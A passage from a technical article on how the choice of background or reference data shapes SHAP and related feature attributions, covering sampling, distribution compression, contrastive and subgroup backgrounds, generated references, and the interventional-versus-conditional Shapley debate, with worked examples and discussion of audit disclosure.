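Kernel SHAP can use the cluster weights, but the version of Permutation SHAP in the study gave every centre the same weight, and DeepExplainer counts every background row equally. Suppose 90 people earn 20,000 and 10 earn 120,000. Their mean income is 30,000, but the unweighted mean of the two cluster centres is 70,000. DeepExplainer users can preserve the weights by repeating each centre in proportion to its cluster's size.

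In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, k-means gave very similar explanations from run to run, but many of them were far from the explanation computed with the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed from the full-training-set result in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with distribution compression, and 6% with random draws. Rerunning k-means would not have revealed this problem, because its explanations varied less between runs than those from the other two methods.

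The study reports similar gaps for neural networks, but these are harder to interpret. For some networks, the sum of the credits and the starting value differed between the sampled and full-background runs, by as much as 0.22 for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. Both runs should have reproduced the same prediction, so something other than the background may have changed. The decision-tree comparison doesn't have this problem.

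A user can partially check any summary with little compute by running the network once on every training row and comparing the mean output with the mean over the summary. In the two-input network, replacing the four corners with the centres (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) reduces the mean output from 0.25 to 0, so the target quantity has changed. A matching mean is weaker evidence because it confirms only the total.

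### Distribution compression

Distribution compression also produces a small background set, but it selects actual rows and tries to preserve the original distribution. Baniecki and colleagues call their method "compress then explain". It measures how well a subset represents the data using the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}[h(R)]-\mathbb{E}_{R\sim Q}[h(R)]\bigr|.$$

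Here P is the full dataset, Q is the subset, and h ranges over a family of functions defined by a similarity measure called a kernel. With the Gaussian kernel that Baniecki and colleagues use, these functions are smooth. The discrepancy is the largest difference between a function's average over the full dataset and its average over the subset.

The interventional value function v(S) is also an average over references, so a subset that gives accurate averages for a wide range of functions should give an accurate v(S) for every group of features S. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in v(S) is at most an estimate of the discrepancy multiplied by a bound on the size of the model's output. This bound covers the worst case and doesn't guarantee that the features are ranked correctly.

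The selection algorithm is kernel thinning, which Raaz Dwivedi and Lester Mackey introduced in 2021. It repeatedly splits the data in half by taking rows two at a time and sending one to each half, using a weighted coin toss that favours keeping the halves similar. After enough splits, it picks the best small subset and swaps individual rows to reduce the discrepancy further.

The four corners show why this can beat random sampling. If a dataset has equal numbers of rows at each corner, a subset with one row from each has a discrepancy of zero and gives exactly the same average credits as the full data. Four random draws include all four corners only 9% of the time.

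Baniecki and colleagues compared their compression method with random sampling on more than 50 datasets, treating explanations computed with the full validation set as the correct answer. For SHAP explanations of neural networks on five tabular tasks, compression reduced the average error by 21% to 45%. They also tested expected gradients, which is closer to DeepExplainer because it averages gradient-based credits over references. The error fell by 35% on handwritten digits, 40% on pictures of clothing and 21% on CIFAR-10. If random-sampling error falls as 1/√N, the 35% reduction is equivalent to using about 2.4 times as many random references, and the 21% reduction to using about 1.6 times as many. Compression took less than a second to select 128 rows from 20,000.

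They also tested k-medoids, a form of clustering that uses actual rows as centres. It did not consistently improve how well the subset matched the data, and it often led to larger errors in the explanations. So clustering can distort a background even without averaging rows together.

The rank results in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* are less encouraging, but they don't contradict these findings. Compression can make each credit more accurate on average and still leave errors larger than the gap between the top two features. That may be why disagreement on Give Me Some Credit fell only from 42.9% to 32.0%. On Diabetes and German Credit, disagreement was slightly higher with compression than with random draws. In the decision-tree comparison with the full background, random draws did clearly better. Compression is worth trying when each explanation takes a lot of computation, but the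 ranks still need checking.

### Choosing N by repeated draws

A user can estimate sampling error from a single random background set. Merrick and Taly calculate the standard deviation of a feature's credits across the N references. Their 95% confidence interval is the average credit ± 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √N. This requires the credit against each reference. DeepExplainer returns only the average, but the user can get the individual credits by passing references one at a time. The formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to k-means centres or compressed sets.

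To rank two features, we need the uncertainty in the difference between their credits. Let g be the average difference and s its standard deviation across references. The difference will typically exceed its 95% margin of error when

$$N>\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{g}\right)^2.$$

In the two-input network, DeepExplainer's credit for the first input minus its credit for the second is 1/3, −1, 1 and 0 when the four corners are used as references. The average is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.72, so N should be at least 288. About one background set in eight would reverse the inputs' order with 100 random references, and almost none would with 1,000. But the exact Shapley values of the two inputs are equal, so the stable order comes entirely from the Rescale rule's approximation error.

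*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives a similar formula for methods that sample groups of features. It adds the two credits' variances, which is correct if their errors are independent. The errors usually aren't independent when the credits are computed against the same references, because the credits are shares of a common total, so when one is unusually high, another is often low. For the two-input network, the formula would give 196 references instead of 288.

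Goldwasser and Hooker also warn against collecting samples until a ranking first looks significant, because each extra look is another chance to be misled by noise. They propose either a test designed for repeated looks or discarding the old samples and testing again on new ones. The second idea is easy to apply to background sets:

1. Decide which part of the explanation matters. It might be the top feature, the set of top three, or the sign of one credit.
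2. Draw five separate background sets of 100 references. Explain the same few dozen explicands with each set, and count how often pairs of runs disagree about the part that matters.
3. If they disagree too often, draw five new sets with four times as many references, which halves the standard error. Adding rows to the old sets would make successive results look more stable than they are, because they would share references.
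4. When the disagreement is low enough, repeat the test with new sets of the same size. If it is still low, use that N.

It's important to use several dozen explicands because five runs give little information about any one case. If a feature comes first in 80% of background draws, it will still come first in all five runs about a third of the time. For one important decision, such as a contested loan refusal, 20 or more draws would be safer. The extra runs aren't wasted, because averaging the attributions from equally large background sets gives the same result as one run over all their references.

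If the training set has only a few hundred rows, using all of them is simpler and leaves no sampling error relative to the training data. With larger datasets, some features may keep switching ranks even at the largest number of reference inputs the user can run. The user should then report those features as tied.

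## Which population the input should be compared with

The population that reference inputs are drawn from determines which difference in the network's output an attribution explains. A hospital could compare a patient's predicted risk with that of everyone in the training data, men of his age, or people the network rates as low-risk. These comparisons would give different attributions even with unlimited references, because drawing more references from a population only makes the attribution for that population more precise.

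### Contrastive questions

Merrick and Taly choose references by first writing the question as "why this rather than that?", where "this" is the explicand and "that" is the background. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also considers ways to interpret Shapley values as contrastive explanations, and cites a 2019 review by Miller, who traced the idea to work by Lipton.

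Merrick and Taly call their procedure "formulate, approximate, explain". The user formulates a question that specifies the references, approximates the Shapley values using a sample of those references, and summarises the results after checking that the average doesn't hide anything important. The order matters because a user who has already seen the attributions could pick whichever references give the most convenient results.

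*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes it "more or less for granted" that people who request an explanation have some other outcome in mind. This is plausible for a borrower who expected to get a loan, but less so for a developer checking a network for faults, who may not know in advance which comparison will expose one. The developer would do better to try several backgrounds and keep the results separate.

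### The whole training population

Using the whole training population gives every explicand the same starting value, so users can compare one person's credits directly with another's. Nobody has to define a subgroup, and explaining why a prediction differs from the average is a reasonable default. But much of the population may be irrelevant to what the user wants to know, and different parts of it can push a feature's credit in opposite directions.

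Both problems appear in Merrick and Taly's model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They explain a surprisingly low prediction, about 0.06, for a highly educated person. They compute attributions against individual references, then use k-means to group the references that produce similar attributions.

| References | Share | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gain |
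|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |

More than half of the references (cluster 2) have low predictions themselves, so comparing with them explains almost nothing. Education gets only −0.01 against everyone because its positive credit against cluster 4 cancels most of its negative credit against the others. A large capital gain also barely shows an effect in the first row because few people in the data have one.

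Clustering the attributions shows differences between references that averaging hides, but it is a poor way to choose a single background because the attributions themselves define the clusters. For example, a user who reports only cluster 5 has selected the 2% of references that make education look most important.

### Comparing an older man with older men

Chen and colleagues tested a narrower comparison on NHANES I, a health survey of Americans aged 25 to 74 with follow-up records of deaths. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 100 units each to predict whether a person would die within fifteen years. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.872, meaning that it assigned a higher risk to a random person who died than to a random person who survived about 87% of the time.

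They used Deep SHAP to explain the prediction for a 74-year-old man against two backgrounds. With 1,000 random people from the training set as the background, age and sex received much of the credit. With 1,000 random men over 60 from the same set, the credit for sex disappeared, the credit for age fell, and the credit for physical activity became much larger.

The result for sex was certain in advance, since every reference was also male. Chen and colleagues explain the rise in the attribution to physical activity differently in the two versions of their paper. In the 2021 preprint, they say that older people are less active than the general population, so an active man stands out more among them. In the 2022 journal version, they suggest instead that activity may extend active life more in older populations.

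A linear model is enough to show that the first reason could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a risk score adds 1 point per year of age, 5 for being male and 10 for high blood pressure, and subtracts 6 for being active. The patient is an active 74-year-old man with high blood pressure. The backgrounds are invented:

| Background | Mean age | Male | High blood pressure | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
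| Everyone | 50 | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Older men | 68 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Older men without high blood pressure | 68 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

For a linear model, each credit is the coefficient times the patient's distance from the background mean:

| Background | Age | Male | Blood pressure | Activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +24 | +2.5 | +8 | −2.4 | 32.1 |
| Older men | +6 | 0 | +4 | −4.2 | 5.8 |
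| Older men without high blood pressure | +6 | 0 | +10 | −3.0 | 13.0 |

Going from the first row to the second reproduces all three changes in the NHANES study, even though activity has the same effect at every age. The journal version's explanation requires an interaction in the network, so that activity changes the prediction more when the other inputs describe an older man. A user could test for this by keeping the older-male background but replacing its activity values with ones drawn at random from the general population. If the credit for activity stayed high, the network's behaviour would explain it. If it fell back, the main cause would be that older men are less active.

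### Using k-means to pick the group

Chen and colleagues also automated the choice of subgroup. They ran k-means with eight clusters on two features of the training data, age and sex. The algorithm assigns rows to clusters to minimise the total squared distance between each row and its cluster's mean. The background for an explicand is the people in the cluster whose mean is nearest to it. These references are real people, unlike the cluster averages in the previous section.

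Chen and colleagues explained the predictions for every member of one cluster of 1,137 men aged 62 to 75, first against 1,000 random people and then against the cluster itself. With the cluster as background, the credits for age centred on zero, sex had no importance, and the order of the remaining features changed.

When a group serves as its own background, every feature's credits centre on zero, whatever the network computes. Swapping the explicand and the reference reverses the sign of each exact Shapley value. Adding the features in one order and removing them in the reverse order passes through the same mixed inputs, so each step has the same size and the opposite sign. Every pair of men appears once in each direction, so their credits cancel. The Rescale rule has essentially the same property because its ratio Δy/Δz doesn't depend on the direction. The narrower background does change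 the spread of the credits for age, since the references now cover only 13 years.

Chen and colleagues recommend clustering on meaningful features that people can't change, such as age and sex. They argue that this reduces the credit those features receive and makes the comparisons easy to interpret. It may also avoid some unrealistic mixed inputs. They report an ablation test that supports the approach, though the test replaced features with the older-male average.

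The recommendation works well for the question "how does this man differ from other men of his age?" A doctor can't make a patient younger, and an explanation dominated by age leaves little room for anything the patient could change. But comparing people with their peers hides problems the peers share. In the table above, high blood pressure gets +8 against everyone and only +4 against older men, because most older men have it. The condition adds the same 10 points to the patient's score either way, and he can still have it treated.

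Using only healthy peers solves this problem, as the last row shows. Meyer, Mejia and colleagues (2025) compare a network's outputs in a similar way in *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*. They trained the network to estimate age from blood tests, using samples from people with no recorded diagnoses or long-term medication. They then corrected each estimate using the median estimate for healthy people of the same age. The remaining gap shows whether someone looks older or younger than healthy people of that age, so a matching attribution would use those people as its background.

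The boundaries between clusters cause another problem. Suppose one cluster covers men aged 50 to 61 with a mean age of 56, and the next covers men aged 62 to 75 with a mean of 68. If risk rises by 1 point a year, a man of 61 gets +5 for age and a man of 63 gets −5, so age appears to raise the younger man's risk but lower the older man's. Comparing each patient with men within five years of his age avoids this abrupt switch, although every patient then has a different starting value.

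The results also depend on the units. If age is in years and sex is 0 or 1, k-means counts a man and a woman of the same age as more alike than two men born two years apart, so it will mostly form age bands containing both sexes. Standardising the features gives sex more influence. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and half the people are men, a difference in sex counts as much as a 30-year difference in age. Users who already want men over 60 can select them directly, as Chen and colleagues did for the 74-year-old.

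### Patient advice and discrimination audits

An auditor checking for sex discrimination should not use an all-male background to explain predictions for men. Merrick and Taly's removals firm has a second, simpler model that hires every man and rejects every woman. Changing the background gives these credits for sex:

| Background | Credit for a male applicant | Credit for a female applicant |
|---|---|---|
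| Men only | 0 | −1 |
| The firm's population, 90% men | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Women only | +1 | 0 |

The model depends only on sex, yet an auditor who compared men with men and women with women would see attributions of zero for every applicant. Comparing people of the same sex removes the effect of sex, which is why the older-male background is useful to a doctor, but the auditor wants to measure that effect.

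The two columns also show that the choice of explicands matters. With the firm's population as background, sex plays only a small role in the explanations for men, but its full importance appears in those for women. An auditor should therefore explain decisions about the people who may have suffered discrimination, using people of the other sex as the background. Changing each applicant's recorded sex and rerunning the model is a useful additional check that requires no background, although it will miss a model that infers sex from other features.

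### The opposite class

Users often want to know why a network made one decision rather than the other. Comparing a refused applicant with accepted applicants answers this more directly than comparing them with all applicants, as Merrick and Taly's loan example showed. Features that are equally common among refused and accepted applicants tend to get little credit, so most of it goes to features that differ.

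However, the opposite class may be very broad. A borrower who narrowly missed out, like the student with the B+ essay, probably wants a comparison with people who did only slightly better, so the richest applicants would be a poor reference. The user must also decide whether "accepted" refers to the network's decisions or to the labels in the data. People who repaid their loans include some whom the network would have refused, so they are the wrong background for explaining its decisions.

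Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, explain cancer classifiers using references from the opposite class. Their inputs are whole-slide images, which are microscope scans of tissue cut into many small patches. A pretrained network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a classifier combines these lists into one prediction for the slide. For a tumour slide, Vu and colleagues draw references from 30 slides without tumours. They chose these over other references, arguing that a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning for the classifier, that the dataset mean favours the most common class, and that random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

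They also change the quantity being explained. Ordinary integrated gradients explains the change in one output. Their version explains the squared distance between the classifier's logits at the explicand and at the reference, so its credits add up to

$$\sum_i \phi_i=\|z(x)-z(r)\|^2,$$

where z is the list of logits. This total can't show which way the prediction moved. Going from logits of (0, 0) to (3, −3) gives 18, and so does going to (−3, 3).

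To test a ranking of patches, Vu and colleagues start with patches from the opposite class and gradually replace them with the slide's own patches, highest-ranked first. The ranking scores higher the sooner the classifier's prediction becomes correct. CLAM is one of their two classifiers, and the datasets for this test cover breast-cancer metastases in lymph nodes and papillary kidney cancer.

| Method | References | Lymph nodes, CLAM | Lymph nodes, simpler classifier | Kidney, CLAM |
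|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.356 | – | 0.092 |
| Plain gradient | None | 0.893 | 0.961 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | Opposite class | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0.093 |
| Expected gradients | Opposite class | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0.097 |
| Contrastive integrated gradients | Opposite class | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.204 |

These results don't support the choice of references. Integrated gradients with opposite-class references did no better than the plain gradient, which uses no references, and on the kidney slides it did about as well as a random ranking. The improvement in the last row comes with the new formula. All the methods that need references used the same ones, so the table doesn't compare them with zeros or the dataset mean. The test also starts from opposite-class patches, which would give opposite-class references an advantage.

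With more than two classes, the analyst also has to decide which class or classes count as the "opposite". The kidney dataset has three types of cancer, and comparing one type with a mixture of the other two answers a different question from comparing it with either alone.

### A reference generated for each image

In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) start by asking why an image classifier chose "apple" and not "orange". Both fruits are round, so the explanation should focus on colour. A random photograph of an orange would also differ from the apple image in background, position and lighting. The nearest orange in the training data would be a better baseline in principle, but it may still be quite different from the apple image.

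They therefore generate a new image that looks like the explicand but belongs to the other class. For a target class t, the ideal reference is

$$r=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\bigl(\|x-\tilde x\|-\log R(\tilde x)-\log S_t(\tilde x)\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the new image x̃ close to the explicand x. R is the probability that the image is realistic, and S_t is the probability that the classifier being explained assigns to the target class. Dropping the second term could produce an image that resembles no real fruit, and dropping the third could leave the apple unchanged.

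Shih and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The type of GAN they use normally has another component that learns to recognise the classes. They replace that component with the user's classifier, so the generated image must be one that the user's classifier labels as an orange.

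They measured the effect on images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. Each combination of object and scene was a separate class. If two classes have the same scene and different objects, the credit should fall on the object, and if only the scene differs, it should fall on the scene. The score divides the average credit per pixel in the shared region by the average in the region that differs, so lower is better. The results in *GANMEX* are for integrated gradients:

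| Reference | Object differs | Scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image in the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images from the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| Generated image | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The generated references did best in both columns, but their score of 1.027 in one column means the unchanged object still got slightly more credit per pixel than the changed scene. Random images from the target class did almost as well in that column. The score also rewards similarity to the input, because a reference that reproduced the shared region exactly would give that region zero credit and score a perfect 0, regardless of how the classifier used the region.

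Another experiment by Shih and colleagues gives a better reason to include the user's classifier in the training. When they trained a GAN with its own class recogniser instead, the references looked similar, but randomising the weights of the user's classifier hardly changed the references or the attribution maps. The maps were therefore not specific to that classifier. When they built the user's classifier into the GAN, randomising its weights changed both the references and the maps.

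A generated reference suits a narrow question about two classes. To explain why a handwritten digit is 0 and not 6, the reference keeps the curved stroke that both digits share and changes the rest. The shared stroke gets no credit, even if the classifier needs it to rule out a 1. The user must also train and check a second model to generate the reference. Shih and colleagues found that quality depended on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the complexity of the task.

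A simpler alternative is to keep the same reference and explain the difference between two outputs. Suppose the apple logit is 2 × roundness + redness and the orange logit is 2 × roundness − redness. The difference is 2 × redness, so roundness gets no credit even against a blank image. Shih and colleagues object that the classifier is unlikely to classify a blank image as an orange, so the orange score may stay near zero all the way from there to the explicand, and subtracting it would change little. This objection is stronger for probabilities than for logits, which can be negative. Explaining a difference in logits takes no extra training, so it is worth trying first.

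### Shuffled DNA sequences

Genomics has a much simpler way of generating references, which is to shuffle the letters of the explicand. This gives a valid DNA sequence with the same composition. Some shuffling methods also preserve the number of times each pair of letters occurs side by side, because pairs such as CG are unusually rare in the human genome. An all-zeros reference does not give a valid sequence. A network that reads DNA usually represents each position with four numbers, one for each letter, and the letter present is marked with a 1, so all zeros means a sequence with no letters, which does not occur in the training data.

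Comparing a sequence with shuffled copies of itself helps explain why the network responds to that particular order of letters. This suits a search for short patterns where proteins bind, but not a test of whether the network relies on overall composition. If the network's output depended only on the proportion of G and C, every shuffle would give the same output as the original, leaving no difference to attribute.

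One shuffle isn't enough, because the pattern may reappear by chance. In a random sequence of 1,000 letters, drawn from four equally common letters, a particular six-letter pattern appears at least once about 22% of the time. If the network simply detects that pattern, roughly one explanation in five would have attributions that sum to zero. Averaging over many shuffles gives a sum of about 0.78. Using many shuffles in DeepExplainer requires the background function described earlier.

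### Matching the context of an anomaly

A user can also build a separate background for each explicand from existing data. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, do this for unusual electricity readings. They argue that random backgrounds make explanations unstable, so they select training rows that resemble the anomaly, using a weighted cosine similarity that gives more weight to the features that matter most to the model overall. They report that this reduced the variability of explanations by about 38% on average across 10 models, five datasets and five explanation techniques.

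There is a good argument for comparing an input with others from a similar context. If a building used too much electricity at 3 a.m. on a cold Sunday, its manager will want a comparison with other cold Sunday nights. If the comparison covered all hours of the year, much of the explanation would be about facts the manager already knows, such as the time of day.

But lower variability doesn't show that the explanations improved. Credits vary because the references differ from one another, so choosing similar references automatically reduces the variation. If every reference were a copy of the anomaly, the credits wouldn't vary at all, but they would all be zero.

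A matched background can reduce the standard error of a credit but increase it relative to the credit, because the credit shrinks too. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 1 and the anomaly is 20 units above the average of a random background whose standard deviation is 10. With 25 references, the standard error is 2, or 10% of the 20-unit credit. If a matched background has a standard deviation of 6.2 and an average only 5 units below the anomaly, the standard error falls by 38% to 1.24, but this is 25% of the 5-unit credit.

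Giving the most important features the largest weights makes this a real risk, because close matches on those features reduce the credit they can receive. Cosine similarity limits the problem somewhat because it compares the pattern of values and ignores their overall size, so a day with the same pattern and half the consumption still counts as a perfect match. A safer rule would match only on circumstances, such as hour, weekday and temperature, and let consumption differ. To show that matching helps, a study would also need to compare the variability with the size of the credits and check whether the explanations identify known faults.

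### Disclosing the background

Published work has shown that a party can bias a SHAP audit through its choice of background data. The removals firm could do so by explaining its decisions about men against an all-male background, without altering its model or reporting a false number. It could defend the choice as a comparison between similar applicants. Anyone who publishes SHAP attributions as evidence about a model should therefore disclose the background data.

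A phrase such as "a sample of the training data" is too vague, because it doesn't say which rows were eligible. A useful disclosure would include:

- the question in words, such as "why did this applicant score higher than the accepted applicants?"
- the source of the references, the rule for selecting them and their number
- the model's average output over them
- the distribution of any feature under audit, such as the percentage of women

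If the references are medical or financial records, the organisation may be unable to publish them. It can still publish the selection rule and summary figures, and give an auditor access to the records. The auditor should also be able to rerun the explanations with different references, since disclosure reveals a one-sided choice but not what another choice would have produced.

Sometimes several organisations need the same reference inputs to compute attributions. Chen and colleagues describe a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Each company can pass credits back through its own model without revealing that model to the others. But the credits can be combined only if all three companies use a consistent set of references, so they have to agree on the set before any of them can explain the decision.

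## Correlated features and unrealistic mixed inputs

Even if every reference is a real person, mixing that person's features with the explicand's can produce someone who could not exist. Suppose a health model uses height and weight. The explicand is a child 115 cm tall weighing 20 kg, and the reference is an adult 175 cm tall weighing 75 kg. One mixed input has the child's height and the adult's weight, which gives a body mass index of 57. The other has the adult's height and the child's weight, which gives an index of 6.5.

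Training fits a network to examples from the data, so it does little to control the output for inputs unlike those examples. Two networks could predict equally well for real people and still give very different risks for an input with a height of 115 cm and a weight of 75 kg. The interventional Shapley value uses the outputs for such inputs, so the two networks could get very different attributions.

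The mixtures are even stranger for images. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and fill in the rest from other digits, producing pictures unlike any real digit. They call such inputs "off-manifold". When features are correlated, real data lie on or near a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features, and mixing two inputs usually produces a point off that surface.

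### A feature that copies another

The simplest case has two features that are always equal. Suppose the background set is (0, 0) and (1, 1), the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the explicand is (1, 1). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) to compare the interventional and conditional value functions.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
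|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two versions differ only in v({2}). The interventional version fixes x₂ at 1 and takes x₁ from both background rows, so it averages f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1 to get 0.5, even though the input (0, 1) never occurs. The conditional version uses only the row in which x₂ is 1, where the output is 1. The interventional credits are φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. The conditional credits are φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

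Many other models give the same outputs as f on this data. Since x₁ − x₂ is always 0 here, we can add any multiple of it to f without changing these outputs.

| Model | Outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Interventional credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 0, 1 | 50.5, −50 | 0.25, 0.25 |

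More data of the same kind would not help a training algorithm choose between these models. A penalty on squared weights would favour the third and make the last very unlikely, but in a large network with many correlated inputs it's hard to know which kind of solution training has produced.

### The argument that an unused feature must get no credit

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional credits of 0.5 and 0 with a causal argument:

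1. The thing to explain is a computation. The numbers that go into it cause the number that comes out, whatever causes what in the outside world.
2. To find what a cause does, we have to set it ourselves. If we merely observe its value, we also learn about everything correlated with it.
3. Setting some inputs to the explicand's values leaves the remaining inputs with their usual joint distribution.
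4. The average output under that intervention is the interventional value function. If the model ignores an input, setting it changes nothing, and its credit is zero.

In the example, if we observe that x₂ is 1, we know that x₁ is 1 too, but setting the program's input x₂ to 1 doesn't change its input x₁. Because the intervention is on the program's inputs and not on the person, Janzing and colleagues need no causal model of the person's real attributes. They conclude that the interventional version used in the SHAP software is the right one, although Lundberg and Lee meant it only as an approximation, and that later attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake.

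Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model f ignores because the dummy condition, one of the Shapley value's defining properties, applies to the value function v rather than to f. In the conditional row of the first table, adding feature 2 to the empty group raises v from 0.5 to 1, so feature 2 is not a dummy in the game, even though f ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that users care about the properties of f, not those of v.

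In one example with records of 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of the ten features, yet conditional values gave credit to the other seven. An analyst who had required a model to ignore a feature could wrongly conclude from such credit that the model still used it.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional values are very sensitive to sparse data. If every feature value of the explicand is unique in the dataset, conditioning on any one of them leaves only the explicand itself. The first feature in any order then receives the whole difference in output, so averaging over orders gives all features equal credit, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Averaging over rows with similar values avoids the problem, but the credits then depend on the similarity threshold. The problem is serious in practice, but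 it comes from one way of estimating conditional values rather than from their definition.

Another of their objections, that conditional values are not linear, is weaker than it looks. Without linearity, the credits for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the credits for each model. In their example, the explicand is (5, 5), and in nearly all the other data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The feature y gets 22.5 for the model y² and nothing for the model x, but only 13.25 for x + y². The totals differ because the calculation for y² omits x as a feature and the calculation for x omits y. If both calculations include both features, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

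Linearity holds for a fixed list of features, and the example shows that conditional credits depend on that list. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same dependence in a linear model of five-year mortality that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When body mass index was added to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell.

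This makes conditional values less useful to auditors. In our example, each of n identical copies of a feature gets 0.5/n. A company could shrink the credit for sex from 0.5 to 0.05 by recording nine more variables that carry the same information, without changing any prediction.

### The argument that explanations should not rest on impossible inputs

Frye and colleagues start from what a trained model is for:

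1. Developers train and test a model on inputs from the data distribution, and users apply it to similar inputs.
2. The model's outputs elsewhere are uncontrolled and may be badly wrong.
3. Two models that agree on every input that can occur behave identically in practice, so they should get the same explanation.
4. Interventional values use outputs at impossible inputs, so they can differ between two such models. Conditional values can't.

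They warn that a company could exploit the fourth point to hide discrimination. If other features determine a person's sex, the company can replace sex in the model with a formula based on those features. The model's predictions for real people all stay the same, but the interventional credit for sex drops to zero. In our example, this means replacing x₁ with x₂.

Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on how much its output changed when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its average interventional credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credits were similar for both networks.

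A defender of interventional values could say that zero is correct because switching the recorded sex no longer affects the output. Sundararajan and Najmi would call the conditional credit for sex a false alarm, whereas Frye and colleagues say that it reveals a bias. The conditional credit does show that sex still carries information about the predictions, but an auditor can check that without either kind of Shapley value by comparing the network's average output for men and for women.

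Their outlier-detection experiment is harder to rebut. In its synthetic data, all 20 features of a normal row are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features follow the opposite value. Frye and colleagues trained an isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, which classified the data perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features received the five largest credits. Interventional explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most. Conditional explanations failed much less often.

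The failures occurred because combining a row of zeros with a row of ones breaks the correlations, so the forest flagged many of the mixed inputs as outliers themselves. The interventional values still accurately describe how the forest responds to those inputs, but they may point to the wrong features when a user asks why the forest flagged a particular row. The experiment is close to a worst case, because the model's only task was to detect odd combinations. It also favors the conditional method, since Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that generated the data and could sample from it directly.

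In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much each feature improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values and not with its interventional values. Frye and colleagues argue that this favours the conditional version, because it reflects how well each feature predicts the outcome. The result also supports Janzing's side, because a quantity we can recover by training 1,024 other models describes the data more than the original model.

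### What the disagreement turns on

The two arguments conflict over whether models that agree on all realistic inputs count as the same model. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers that always agree until the second one breaks and reads 0. The break doesn't affect the model f = x₁, but it causes f = x₂ to make mistakes. An engineer would want to know in advance which thermometer the model uses, but the conditional credits are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, so they don't show which one it uses. A scientist studying which measurements carry information about the outcome has no reason to prefer either thermometer, so equal credit suits that purpose better.

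*True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world. Its two experiments support this advice less strongly than they appear to.

For the first purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That ranking was bound to do well, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, and a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the drop in log-odds from setting it to its mean. The test also changes one feature at a time, which real applicants often can't do. Someone who pays off a loan changes their total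 debt, monthly payments and number of open accounts together.

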